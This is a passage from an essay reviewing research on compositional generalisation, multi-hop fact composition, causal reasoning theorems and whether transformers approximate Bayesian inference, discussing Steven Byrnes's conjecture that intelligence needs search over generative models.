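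The third step is the weakest, as the commenter also suspected. It is an empirical claim about what training produces, and Gwern Branwen argues the opposite in an essay on the *scaling hypothesis*. Branwen says that networks trained on many tasks learn amortised Bayesian inference, which builds in informative priors and makes them much more sample-efficient. If so, a network might learn slowly during training and then pick up new tasks quickly from its input. That would not answer Byrnes's doubts, which were about changing the weights.

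The size of the gap in data efficiency is also unclear. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* contrasts a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours with self-driving systems trained on billions of miles of data, and suggests that Byrnes takes such gaps as a sign that much better algorithms must exist. Byrnes replied that he had not been making that argument there. He agreed that the two cases are not comparable, because the teenager also has years of life experience.

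### Tests on new combinations

Lake and Marco Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested recurrent networks on SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands to be turned into sequences of actions. "Jump twice", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. In another test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but every other verb in all sorts of combinations. On commands that combined "jump" with other words, the best network scored about 1%. When the test required longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was about 21%.

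The networks had clearly not learned "twice" as a part they could attach to any verb. But they had been trained from scratch on only this miniature language. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) cites a 2020 finding that ordinary pre-training on text matches or outperforms architectures designed specially for SCAN and a related test, CFQ. It also cites later work that still found significant failures of composition in pre-trained models.

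Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested larger models on tasks that take many steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then solved almost all problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Models tended to get an answer right when they had seen pieces of the same calculation in training, which suggested to the researchers that the models were matching fragments instead of applying a general method. The researchers also argued that small errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

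These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but the failures are still informative. Long multiplication involves no search, because the procedure fixes every step, so GPT-4 could not have failed at it because it lacked a search algorithm. Dziri and colleagues also tested logic puzzles that do require search, in which the solver has to work out who lives in which house, and accuracy fell sharply on larger puzzles too. Since performance collapsed on both kinds of task, the shared cause was more likely the length of the chain of steps than the lack of a search algorithm.

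In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer in the ability they had shown to be missing. They gave it a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented language. In each puzzle, the transformer saw a few instructions in nonsense words together with their outputs, and had to carry out a new instruction that combined the same words. The meanings changed from one puzzle to the next, so memorising them did not help. On a new language, the trained network gave the correct output about 80% of the time, which was about as often as people did. A network trained in the same style was more than 99% accurate on the "jump" test, but it still failed on outputs longer than those in its training.

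This result is a serious problem for the view that compositional behaviour needs a purpose-built search. The architecture was standard, nobody programmed a search into it, and only the training was new. The network could have learned some kind of search internally, and its answers alone can't rule this out, but the result removes one reason for insisting that it must have. The evidence is limited because the languages were tiny and the training drilled exactly the skill the test measured.

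### Joining facts without written steps

Recent experiments have mostly studied a simpler kind of composition, in which a model must join two facts within a single forward pass. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, give the example "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" To answer, a model has to recall that the friend is Thierry and then recall Thierry's birthday. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Thierry, whom the question never names, the bridge entity.

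A model can also answer such questions by a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because she and that country often appear together in its training text. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that performance drops by nearly a factor of three when such shortcuts are removed.

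Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which rule out shortcuts. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

Karmim and colleagues controlled all of the training data. They invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a university and a closest friend, and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on their biographies. The models answered up to 97% of questions about single facts correctly, but only about 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. With the best mix of formats, the model answered 76% of new two-hop questions about those people correctly. Accuracy stayed at about 1% for people who appeared only in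 plain biographies, and accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% for everyone. The added text helped only if some of it left out the bridge entity.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learn associations tied to particular people instead of a reusable way of combining facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities and on 273,600 two-hop combinations. They left 5% of the facts out of every combination, so those facts appeared only on their own. The network slowly learned to use such a fact as the first hop, but it never learned to use one as the second.

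Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the different roles of the network's lower and upper layers. When the network answers a question about one fact, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers look up the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to do the second lookup. If the second fact appeared in training only on its own, the upper layers never learned to look it up, and the network can't pass the bridge entity back to the lower layers, where that fact can be looked up.

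To test part of this account, the researchers replaced the activations representing the bridge entity with activations for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later it often made no difference, and over the same period the network got better at new combinations. So the network had come to represent an entity in much the same way wherever it appeared, just as *x* must mean the same thing in both equations.

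Their remedy was to make the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the network in effect runs the same four layers twice. The second lookup can then use the same machinery as the first:

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| seen in combinations | seen in combinations | perfect | 100% |
| seen only alone | seen in combinations | improves late in training | 97% |
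| seen in combinations | seen only alone | near chance | 97% |
| seen only alone | seen only alone | near chance | 84% |

The improvement was smaller with a Llama-style network, which reached 83% and 54% in the last two rows. On real facts written in ordinary English, the looped GPT-style network scored 79% and 66%. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gets some of the same benefit by changing only the data. It presents single facts in the position where the network will need them for a second hop, and finds that under some conditions the network can then use facts it has never seen combined with others.

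These results complicate the claim by Karmim and colleagues that practice on combinations is necessary, since a looped network doesn't need to have practised combining each fact. However, Zhang and colleagues held back particular facts, while Karmim and colleagues held back whole people. Neither experiment shows that a loop would help with entities that never appear in any combination.

Language models can also have difficulty combining facts when all of them are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models three sentences stating three people's birth years, and three more that each said someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The question asked for the birth year of one of these other people, so guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Allen-Zhu tested models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them trained on a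 trillion tokens, before any further training to follow instructions or reason. Nearly all scored within five percentage points of guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when he added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

Yet a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters got close to perfect on a related multi-hop task when it saw examples of the skill throughout training. The model also had an added component that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. Allen-Zhu recommends putting such examples into the training data early. In comparing architectures, he also argues that what a mechanism can express matters less than what the model learns in training. Similarly, transformers were able to do both his multi-hop task and Lake and Baroni's puzzles, but ordinary training had not taught them to.

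None of this research shows that composing facts requires a search. A two-hop question already specifies which facts to join and in what order, so the network needs only two lookups and a bridge entity represented in a form that the second lookup can use. Networks that fail do so because they can't reuse what they know, and the loop helps by making reuse easier. The evidence therefore supports premise 3, that a system has to combine stored parts, much better than it supports premise 4. It also somewhat supports Byrnes's doubts about transformers, because ordinary training often leaves them unable to combine facts they have learned.

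Zhang and colleagues tested only forward questions, which include the route to follow. The reverse question, which asks what two relations lead from one entity to another, would call for search. Each entity in their data has 20 outgoing relations, so there are 400 possible two-step routes from it and 8,000 three-step routes. A network could try the routes, work from both ends, or rely on guesses learned from similar cases. The banana blanket is closer to the reverse question, since the listener knows the two ends and has to find the link between them.

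## Whether causal reasoning requires such a search

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes listed counterfactual reasoning, which considers what would have happened if things had gone differently, as one benefit of a large stock of generative models. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, went further and argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. There is good support for the idea that a capable agent needs causal knowledge, but much less for the idea that it must search to use that knowledge.

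### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association questions concern what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as how often treated patients recover. Intervention questions concern what would happen if someone changed something, such as how many patients would recover if doctors treated everyone. Counterfactual questions concern how a particular case would have turned out under other circumstances, such as whether an untreated patient who stayed ill would have recovered with the treatment.

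Suppose that half of 1,000 patients are severely ill and the rest mildly ill, and that doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The treatment raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

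Treated patients recover less often overall, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. But if doctors treated everyone, 90% of the mild half and 50% of the severe half would recover, which makes 70%. If they treated no one, the figure would be 60%. Pearl writes do(treat) for imposing the treatment, and the two calculations differ only in how they weight the groups, *s*:

P(recovery | treated) = Σₛ P(*s* | treated) × P(recovery | treated, *s*) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

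P(recovery | do(treat)) = Σₛ P(*s*) × P(recovery | treated, *s*) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The second formula is right only because severity came first and influenced who got the treatment. Suppose instead that doctors recorded severity after treatment, and that the drug's side effects raise the share of people who are severely ill from 20% to 80%. Every number in the table could stay the same, but treating everyone would now give 58% and treating no one 72%. Data from more patients would not distinguish the two situations, because both produce the same table.

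Even a perfect trial would leave the counterfactual question open. Suppose 50% of severe patients recover with the treatment and 40% recover without it. The drug might rescue 10% of these patients and harm nobody, or it might rescue 50% and harm the 40% who would have recovered without it. Of the 60% who stay ill when untreated, the drug would have saved one in six under the first account and five in six under the second. Choosing between these accounts requires some knowledge of how the drug works inside a patient.

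### The causal hierarchy theorem

Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every causal system, knowing all the answers at one level is not enough to determine all the answers at the level above. "Almost every" means that a system with randomly chosen probabilities has zero chance of being an exception. Some questions at the higher level can still be answered from the data alone, and further assumptions can make more of them answerable. For example, anyone who knows that severity came before treatment can calculate the 70% from the table.

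A language model can learn about more than associations even though it observes only text, because some of that text describes interventions and their results. Medical journals report what happened when researchers assigned treatments at random, and programmers on forums describe changing a line and seeing the error go away. Accident reports contain counterfactual reasoning. To predict such text well, a model has to learn something about the results of interventions. The theorem would apply to a network that had seen only the table of patients. It does not settle how much causal knowledge a language model extracts from text, or whether the model can use that knowledge in a case nobody has written about.

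### What an agent must know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt point out that a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby establishes only that at least one optimal controller of a system responds to the system's state according to a fixed rule. That rule could prescribe the same response to every state, so the theorem does not prove that every good controller must have a model of the system, although people often cite it as proof.

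Their own theorem starts from an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. They assume the following:

- The environment consists of variables that affect one another, each with a finite number of possible values.
- The agent knows what has changed and makes one decision, which affects its payoff but not the variables that the payoff depends on.
- No single decision rule is best whatever the environment is like.
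- The agent does well after any change from a large class, which includes fixing a variable at some value, shifting its value, and choosing at random among such changes.

They measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. If the regret is zero, the agent's decisions are enough to identify the full causal graph of the variables that affect the payoff, along with all its probabilities. If the regret is small, the decisions are enough to identify an approximate graph. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Like the hierarchy theorem, this result holds for almost all environments.

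The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient will recover and wins a pound if it is right. It knows that doctors have treated the patient with probability *q*, and that otherwise something has made recovery impossible. If *p* is the recovery rate when doctors treat everyone, this patient's chance of recovery is *q* × *p*. A good bettor bets on recovery as long as that chance exceeds one half, so it switches at *q* = 1/(2*p*). An investigator who varies *q* and sees the switch at 0.714 can work out that *p* is 0.70. If the drug caused severe illness, the switch would come at 0.862, which gives a *p* of 0.58.

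The investigator can then use the recovery rate to work out what share of treated patients are severe. From bets about patients whose severity someone has fixed, the investigator learns that treated patients recover 90% of the time if mild and 50% if severe. A recovery rate of 70% therefore means that half of the treated patients are severe, and a rate of 58% means that 80% are. The drug causes severe illness if the share of severe patients drops to 20% when doctors treat no one, but not if the share stays the same. Bets about recovery alone can therefore distinguish the two situations, which the table could not. Richens and Everitt repeat the procedure one variable at a time until they have the whole graph. They measured how the graph's errors grow with regret in 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables.

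The theorem's most obvious weakness is that it assumes the agent is told what has changed. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, an online explanation of the proof, objects that real agents have to find this out through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that this is strictly harder, so any agent that can do it could also cope when told the change, and the theorem covers that agent too. The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether any agent is robust enough. The changes in the theorem can produce any probability distribution over the variables, and no person or machine does well under all of them. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would encode a less complete model.

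The assumption that the decision does not affect the environment excludes most of what agents do, but a similar result holds without it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves this for agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory.

Another objection in the *Illustrated Summary* is harder to answer: "world model" is a misleading term here because it describes how a mind works inside, while the theorem concerns only behaviour. Economists can likewise calculate a utility function from someone's consistent bets, but that doesn't show that the person consults one. The recovered model also depends on which variables the investigator asks about. Questioning a doctor about salt intake and blood pressure would produce a different causal graph from questioning the same doctor about diet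 and life expectancy. *Math for AI safety* (2026) agrees that the theorem does not show how, or whether, the agent represents the model. It also lists as an open problem how well the extraction works with samples of the agent's behaviour, since the proof assumes unlimited exact queries.

### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in one environment with fixed rules. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

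They prove that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in this estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose a transition has a probability of 0.7 and an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, and at most about 0.007 if it can handle goals with 10,001.

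In this proof, the investigator gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can try an action ten times and get a certain result more than *r* times, or try it ten times and get that result at most *r* times. The agent's choice shows which outcome it is more likely to achieve. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect agent switches from the first option to the second when *r* goes from six to seven. From that switch, the investigator can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the range is only about 0.01 wide.

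The result depends on the agent having many goals. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. An environment of that size can have up to 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Many single goals need only a rule that picks one action in each state. There are 5²⁰ such rules, so one rule contains about 46 bits of information, which is too few to specify that many probabilities. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the very next state need not encode any of the probabilities, because it only has to identify the best action. The trained agents in their experiment failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

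Pursuing many goals can require less causal knowledge than coping with changes to the environment. Suppose a patient's heart rate and blood pressure change together between one observation and the next, and one causes the other. An agent that knows how both respond to each of its own actions can plan for any goal without knowing which is the cause. It would need to know which is the cause only if someone else altered one of them directly.

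Later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims the result for agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends it to agents that do well only on average, though showing that they have counterfactual knowledge still requires further assumptions.

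### Where a search might come in

Neither theorem shows that a capable agent searches. Richens and colleagues say they proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Their theorem holds for any architecture, including an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. The table would encode the world model, but the agent would only look up actions. No one could build such a table for a realistic world, but a network trained on enough goals might partly approximate it through amortised inference.

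Bengio and Hu separate a system's world model from the machinery that uses it to answer questions. They describe a causal model as a huge family of probability distributions, one for each possible intervention. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which can be left alone, set to yes or set to no, there are 3²⁰ interventions, or about 3.5 billion. A compact model covers them all, and using it doesn't necessarily require a search, since computing the 70% from the table of patients took only one weighted sum.

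Finding the right causal model is more likely to require search. Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops, and ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. But Bengio and Hu cite work in which a network learned to approximate the posterior over such graphs, so here too training can replace much of the search. Choosing a plan may also require search. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model contains enough information to identify the best decisions for any payoff, but an agent still has to find them.

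Counterfactual questions fit Byrnes's conjecture best. Pearl's method for answering them has three steps: work out the hidden circumstances from what happened, change one thing, and run the model forward again. The first step calculates a posterior over hidden causes, as analysis by synthesis does. For the untreated patient, the only two possibilities to weigh are that the drug would have helped and that nothing would have. With many interacting causes, a system would have to approximate the posterior, by searching or some other method.

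### Where causal beliefs come from

Byrnes doesn't think causality is built into the brain. In a comment under his 2020 essay, he suggested that it emerges quickly once a brain can memorise sequences of events and combine them with its other models. Someone who remembers swinging a foot, kicking the ball and watching it fly away is already close to believing that kicks make balls fly. A memory of the ball staying put when nobody kicks it supplies the contrast. He added that he was less confident about this than he sounded.

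This works for the ball because the child decides when to kick, and little else differs between the two memories. Someone who merely watched the hospital would remember many treated patients who stayed ill and many untreated ones who recovered, and would wrongly conclude that the drug was harmful. So memorised sequences give reliable causal beliefs only when the learner or someone else has varied the cause independently of everything else that affects the outcome, or when the learner already knows which other differences matter and corrects for them.

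Some people therefore expect the problem to shrink as language models become agents. An agent that runs code or operates a browser receives interventional data, because it can observe how the world responds to its actions. In the hospital example, a system trained on doctors' records would learn recovery rates of 58% and 72%, whereas one that assigned treatments at random would learn rates of 70% and 60%. Agents are thus a good answer to the claim that language models can never get the right kind of data. However, an agent can experiment only on things it can change, and even unlimited experiments would not answer the counterfactual question about the untreated patient.

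### Tests of language models

Early tests of language models gave conflicting impressions of their causal reasoning. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan (2023) gave models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes which. GPT-4 got 97% of a standard set of pairs right, 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method. It also answered 92% of a set of everyday counterfactual questions correctly. But the earlier methods had to work from measurements of the variables, while GPT-4 could rely on what people had written about them. The researchers found that the models had memorised part of the set of pairs, but also that they did well on material newer than their training data.

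*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig, Dhami and Kersting, 2023) argues that language models recite causal facts. Text contains statements of these facts, so a model can learn which ones tend to appear together and repeat them without being able to work out new ones. A model could therefore know that altitude affects temperature without ever measuring either. This argument concedes that text conveys more than association, so the dispute is about whether models can work out unfamiliar cases. Richens and Everitt say it is unresolved whether such scores reflect real causal reasoning.

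Jin and colleagues (2023) tried to rule out recitation in *CLadder*, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Each question supplies a causal graph and the necessary probabilities in words, as in the hospital example, and many use made-up terms or contradict common sense. GPT-4 got 62% right, where guessing would give about 50%. It got 70% when prompted to identify the graph, classify the question and write out the formula before calculating. With that prompt, it scored 83% on association, 67% on intervention and 62% on counterfactuals. A model could lose points for faulty arithmetic even if it chose the right formula. Because each question supplies the causal graph, answering it requires calculation but little or no search.

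Counterfactuals still seemed difficult for much stronger models in more recent tests. *CounterBench* (Chen et al., 2025) contains 1,000 counterfactual questions, on which most models did about as well as guessing. A prompt that made the models explore possible answers and backtrack raised their scores considerably. The prompt added no causal facts, so at least some of the failures came from how the models had approached the questions.

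Vashishtha and colleagues (2025) argued in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many supposed tests of counterfactual reasoning let models skip the first of Pearl's three steps. They tested models on short computer programs with a hidden value. The model saw a program's output and had to infer the hidden value before it could tell what a different input would have produced. Models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were 25–40% less accurate on these questions than on questions about interventions. Training smaller models on worked solutions did not help them with new kinds of problem, but reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did.

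Of these tests, this one is closest to Byrnes's conjecture, because the models struggled when they had to find the hidden cause of an outcome. But the counterfactual questions also take more steps, and extra steps can cause errors even in tasks that need no search, such as long multiplication. The models are more than a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed. The improvement from reinforcement learning suggests that a standard architecture can learn to do better at this, at least when it can write out its reasoning.

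## Whether transformers approximate probabilistic inference

Byrnes wrote in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* that he felt "pretty comfortable imagining" one trained transformer layer approximating one step of message passing. He liked the hypothesis because it fitted his strong belief that GPT-3 had learned human-like concepts and could search through and combine them much as people do. Nobody could check the hypothesis on GPT-3, because nobody knows the correct posterior for ordinary text. Researchers have since trained small transformers on artificial data whose exact posterior they can calculate, and compared that posterior with the networks' predictions and activations.

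### How a layer could pass a message

In the earlier example of a three-letter word, the neighbours of an unclear middle letter sent it the messages "H 0.8, A 0.2" and "H 0.9, A 0.1". These favour H by odds of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 36 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, 1.4 + 2.2 = 3.6, which suits the residual stream because it is a running sum. If each position stores its current belief as log-odds in its vector, attention can fetch the neighbours' messages and add them to that belief. The feedforward network can then compute the next round's message from the new belief.

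The single-author preprint *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that every layer of a transformer is a round of message passing, whatever its weights. The claim covers transformers whose feedforward networks use the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds into probabilities. If so, a transformer with random weights also passes messages, on a graph that describes nothing of interest. Byrnes's hypothesis is about what training produces, so a result that holds for all weights can't support it. Coppola also constructs weights that would give exact posteriors on graphs without loops, which shows at most that suitable weights exist.

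A GPT-style transformer also differs from the textbook algorithm in ways that could cause problems. Attention mixes values in proportions that add up to 1, so it averages messages instead of adding them. The average of the two messages above is only 6 to 1, or 0.86. A layer can avoid this by running several attention operations side by side, one for each neighbour, and adding their outputs. Otherwise the network needs another way to track how much evidence it has. Each position can also draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the middle letter can never receive a message from the last one, and the combined belief has to form at a later position. Finally, message passing leaves out of each message whatever the recipient contributed, to avoid counting the same evidence twice, and attention doesn't do this automatically.

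In the comments on his essay, Byrnes said that a new paper relating transformers to Hopfield networks, an old model of associative memory, might be relevant, though he had not yet digested it. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) showed that attention is equivalent to one step of retrieving a stored pattern from a partial cue. This kind of retrieval could fetch a message, but something else would still have to combine it with the other messages.

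If transformers approximate probabilistic inference, a network's output probabilities should match the posterior, its activations should contain the intermediate beliefs, and changing those beliefs should change the output as Bayes' rule prescribes. The hypothesis would be doubtful if the outputs were not consistent with any posterior, or if researchers traced correct answers to some other kind of calculation.

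### In-context learning as probabilistic inference

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues gave an influential account of in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022). They supposed that a hidden concept, such as a topic or a format, shapes each document in the training data. A good predictor then has to work out the concept from the text so far:

p(next word | prompt) = Σ over concepts of p(next word | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

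If a prompt lists several people with their nationalities, each example makes the concept "name, then nationality" more probable, and the model continues the pattern. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a predictor that works this way finds the right concept even though a list of examples looks unlike an ordinary document. They also produced in-context learning in both small transformers and small recurrent networks trained on artificial text, so the effect does not depend on attention. In this account, the prompt selects among concepts the model learned in training, which fits Byrnes's view that activations can adapt quickly without the model gaining a new concept.

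Samuel Müller and colleagues trained transformers directly for the same ability in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). They drew many small datasets from a chosen prior, hid one value in each, and trained a transformer to predict it from the rest. This is amortised inference with a whole dataset as the input. The network's predictions closely matched those of Gaussian processes, a statistical method with a known exact posterior. On some harder problems, the network was over 200 times faster than the usual approximations.

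*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a general reason to expect such matches. It sets out the standard proof, which applies to any architecture, that the predictor with the lowest possible training loss averages over hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities. A network whose predictions match the posterior on data like its training data has therefore been trained well, but it could be using any method, including memorisation if the dataset is small enough. Finding out which method it uses requires testing it on unfamiliar inputs or examining its activations.

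### A tree with a known answer

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) reports the available experiment that comes closest to testing the message-passing idea. The researchers generated each sequence from a tree. A symbol at the root produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and after four rounds there are 16. The transformer receives only these 16. There are four possible symbols, and fixed probabilities govern which pairs each can produce. Message passing gives the exact probability of any hidden symbol because a tree has no loops.

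The researchers trained four-layer transformers, with one layer per level of the tree, either to name the root or to fill in one missing symbol. With enough data, the networks did about as well as exact message passing. Their probabilities were also close to the exact ones, even though training had shown them only the symbol that occurred. When the researchers tested networks on sequences from a different process, in which some of the dependencies were missing, accuracy dropped to the level that exact message passing reaches if it wrongly assumes the training process. These errors are better evidence that the networks approximate message passing than their earlier accuracy is, because training had not rewarded the errors.

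The activations were also consistent with probabilistic inference. In the networks that filled in missing symbols, attention linked neighbouring symbols in the early layers and larger blocks in later layers. Probes of each layer could recover a symbol's ancestors up to about the corresponding level of the tree, but did worse on higher ancestors.

But these networks had four layers, while standard message passing takes eight steps, four up to the root and four back down, so the layers don't match the steps one to one. Garnier-Brun and colleagues worked out how four layers could be enough, by storing extra information at each position and doing the downward calculation at the same time as the upward one. They offer this as a possible implementation, not an exact account of what their networks do. Unlike in GPT-3, each position in these networks could also attend to later positions as well as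 earlier ones.

### Beliefs that change over time

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues looked for beliefs directly in the activations of transformers trained on the output of hidden Markov models. In these models, an unseen state changes at random, and each state makes some symbols more likely than others. With three states, an observer's belief about the current state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. An ideal observer's beliefs can form a fractal in this triangle, and the researchers found that fractal in the residual stream with a linear probe. In one case, the activations distinguished beliefs that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The probe shows that the activations contain this information, but it doesn't establish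 that the network uses it.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how exact the resulting predictions can be. In one task, the network sees pairs from a secret code that assigns each of 20 inputs a different output, then predicts the output for a new input. After ten pairs, ten outputs remain possible, each with a probability of 0.1, so the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average.

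There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes, too many for the network to have memorised. It doesn't have to consider them, because spreading the probability evenly over the outputs not used so far gives the exact posterior, and that requires only a list of the used outputs. A recurrent network did almost as well. The task shows that finding a correct posterior over an enormous number of hypotheses sometimes takes no search.

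The other main task used hidden Markov models with five states. Each prompt began with the probabilities of a newly generated model, followed by 20 symbols. After each symbol, the correct belief is

belief in state *s* now ∝ p(symbol | *s*) × Σ over *s*′ of p(*s* | *s*′) × previous belief in *s*′

The sum is a message from the previous moment, so this is message passing along a chain. On 20 symbols, a nine-layer transformer's uncertainty differed from the correct value by 0.000075 bits on average. A second transformer of almost the same size, trained for a comparison of architectures, was off by 0.049 bits, about 650 times as much. So transformers don't reliably reach the accuracy of between 0.001 and 0.0001 bits that the abstract claims, though a well-tuned one did.

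Agarwal and colleagues infer that the network learned a recursive algorithm that works at any position. A single forward pass can't literally run such an algorithm, because nine layers can't carry out 20 sequential updates. The network must combine several observations at once, or use only the recent ones, since the influence of old observations fades. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), describing the computation as a parallel, partial version of Bayesian updating.

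Both tasks also leave out the search Byrnes had in mind, because the prompt supplies the generative model and the network only has to track five states within it. Agarwal and colleagues say they have shown filtering and elimination, but not a general ability to choose between models.

### Keeping count of the evidence

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, September 2026) traces how a network compensates for the averaging that attention does. The task has a hidden cause with two effects, as flu might cause both a fever and a cough. The cause and effects are each plus or minus, and each effect agrees with the cause with a fixed probability, say 0.8. The network receives all three in random order and predicts each from those before it. With a probability of 0.8, if one effect is plus, the odds that the cause is plus are 4 to 1. If both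 are plus, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, and if the two disagree, the odds are even.

The researchers trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The data came from three such systems with different symbols and probabilities. For one of the three, training never included inferring the cause from both effects, so to do this the network had to apply the method it had learned from the other two.

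In every network, only one attention layer was useful, and it roughly averaged the symbols it had received. It produced what the researchers call a belief coordinate, a direction in the residual stream along which the network's belief about the cause varies. This coordinate has only three values, for evidence that favours plus, favours minus or cancels out. Two effects that agree give the same value as one effect alone, so the coordinate does not distinguish odds of 4 to 1 from odds of 16 to 1.

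The count comes from the vector's length. Each symbol's vector also encodes which of the three variables it stands for, and averaging two different variables makes that part of the vector shorter. Just before the output, transformers rescale every vector to a standard size. A shorter vector is scaled up more, which magnifies the belief it encodes, so two symbols produce more confidence than one. In the held-out system the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the others, so the networks favoured the right value there but with too little confidence.

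Mohammadpour and Franke also intervened on the model's activations. If the cause is plus with probability 0.8, an effect not yet seen should be plus with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. When they pushed the belief coordinate up or down, the predictions for the cause and the unseen effect moved together about as this relation requires. This evidence, which probes alone can't provide, shows that a transformer can use an internal belief as Bayes' rule prescribes. It also shows that the mechanism can be improvised and slightly inaccurate where training did not calibrate it.

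### Where large models depart from Bayes' rule

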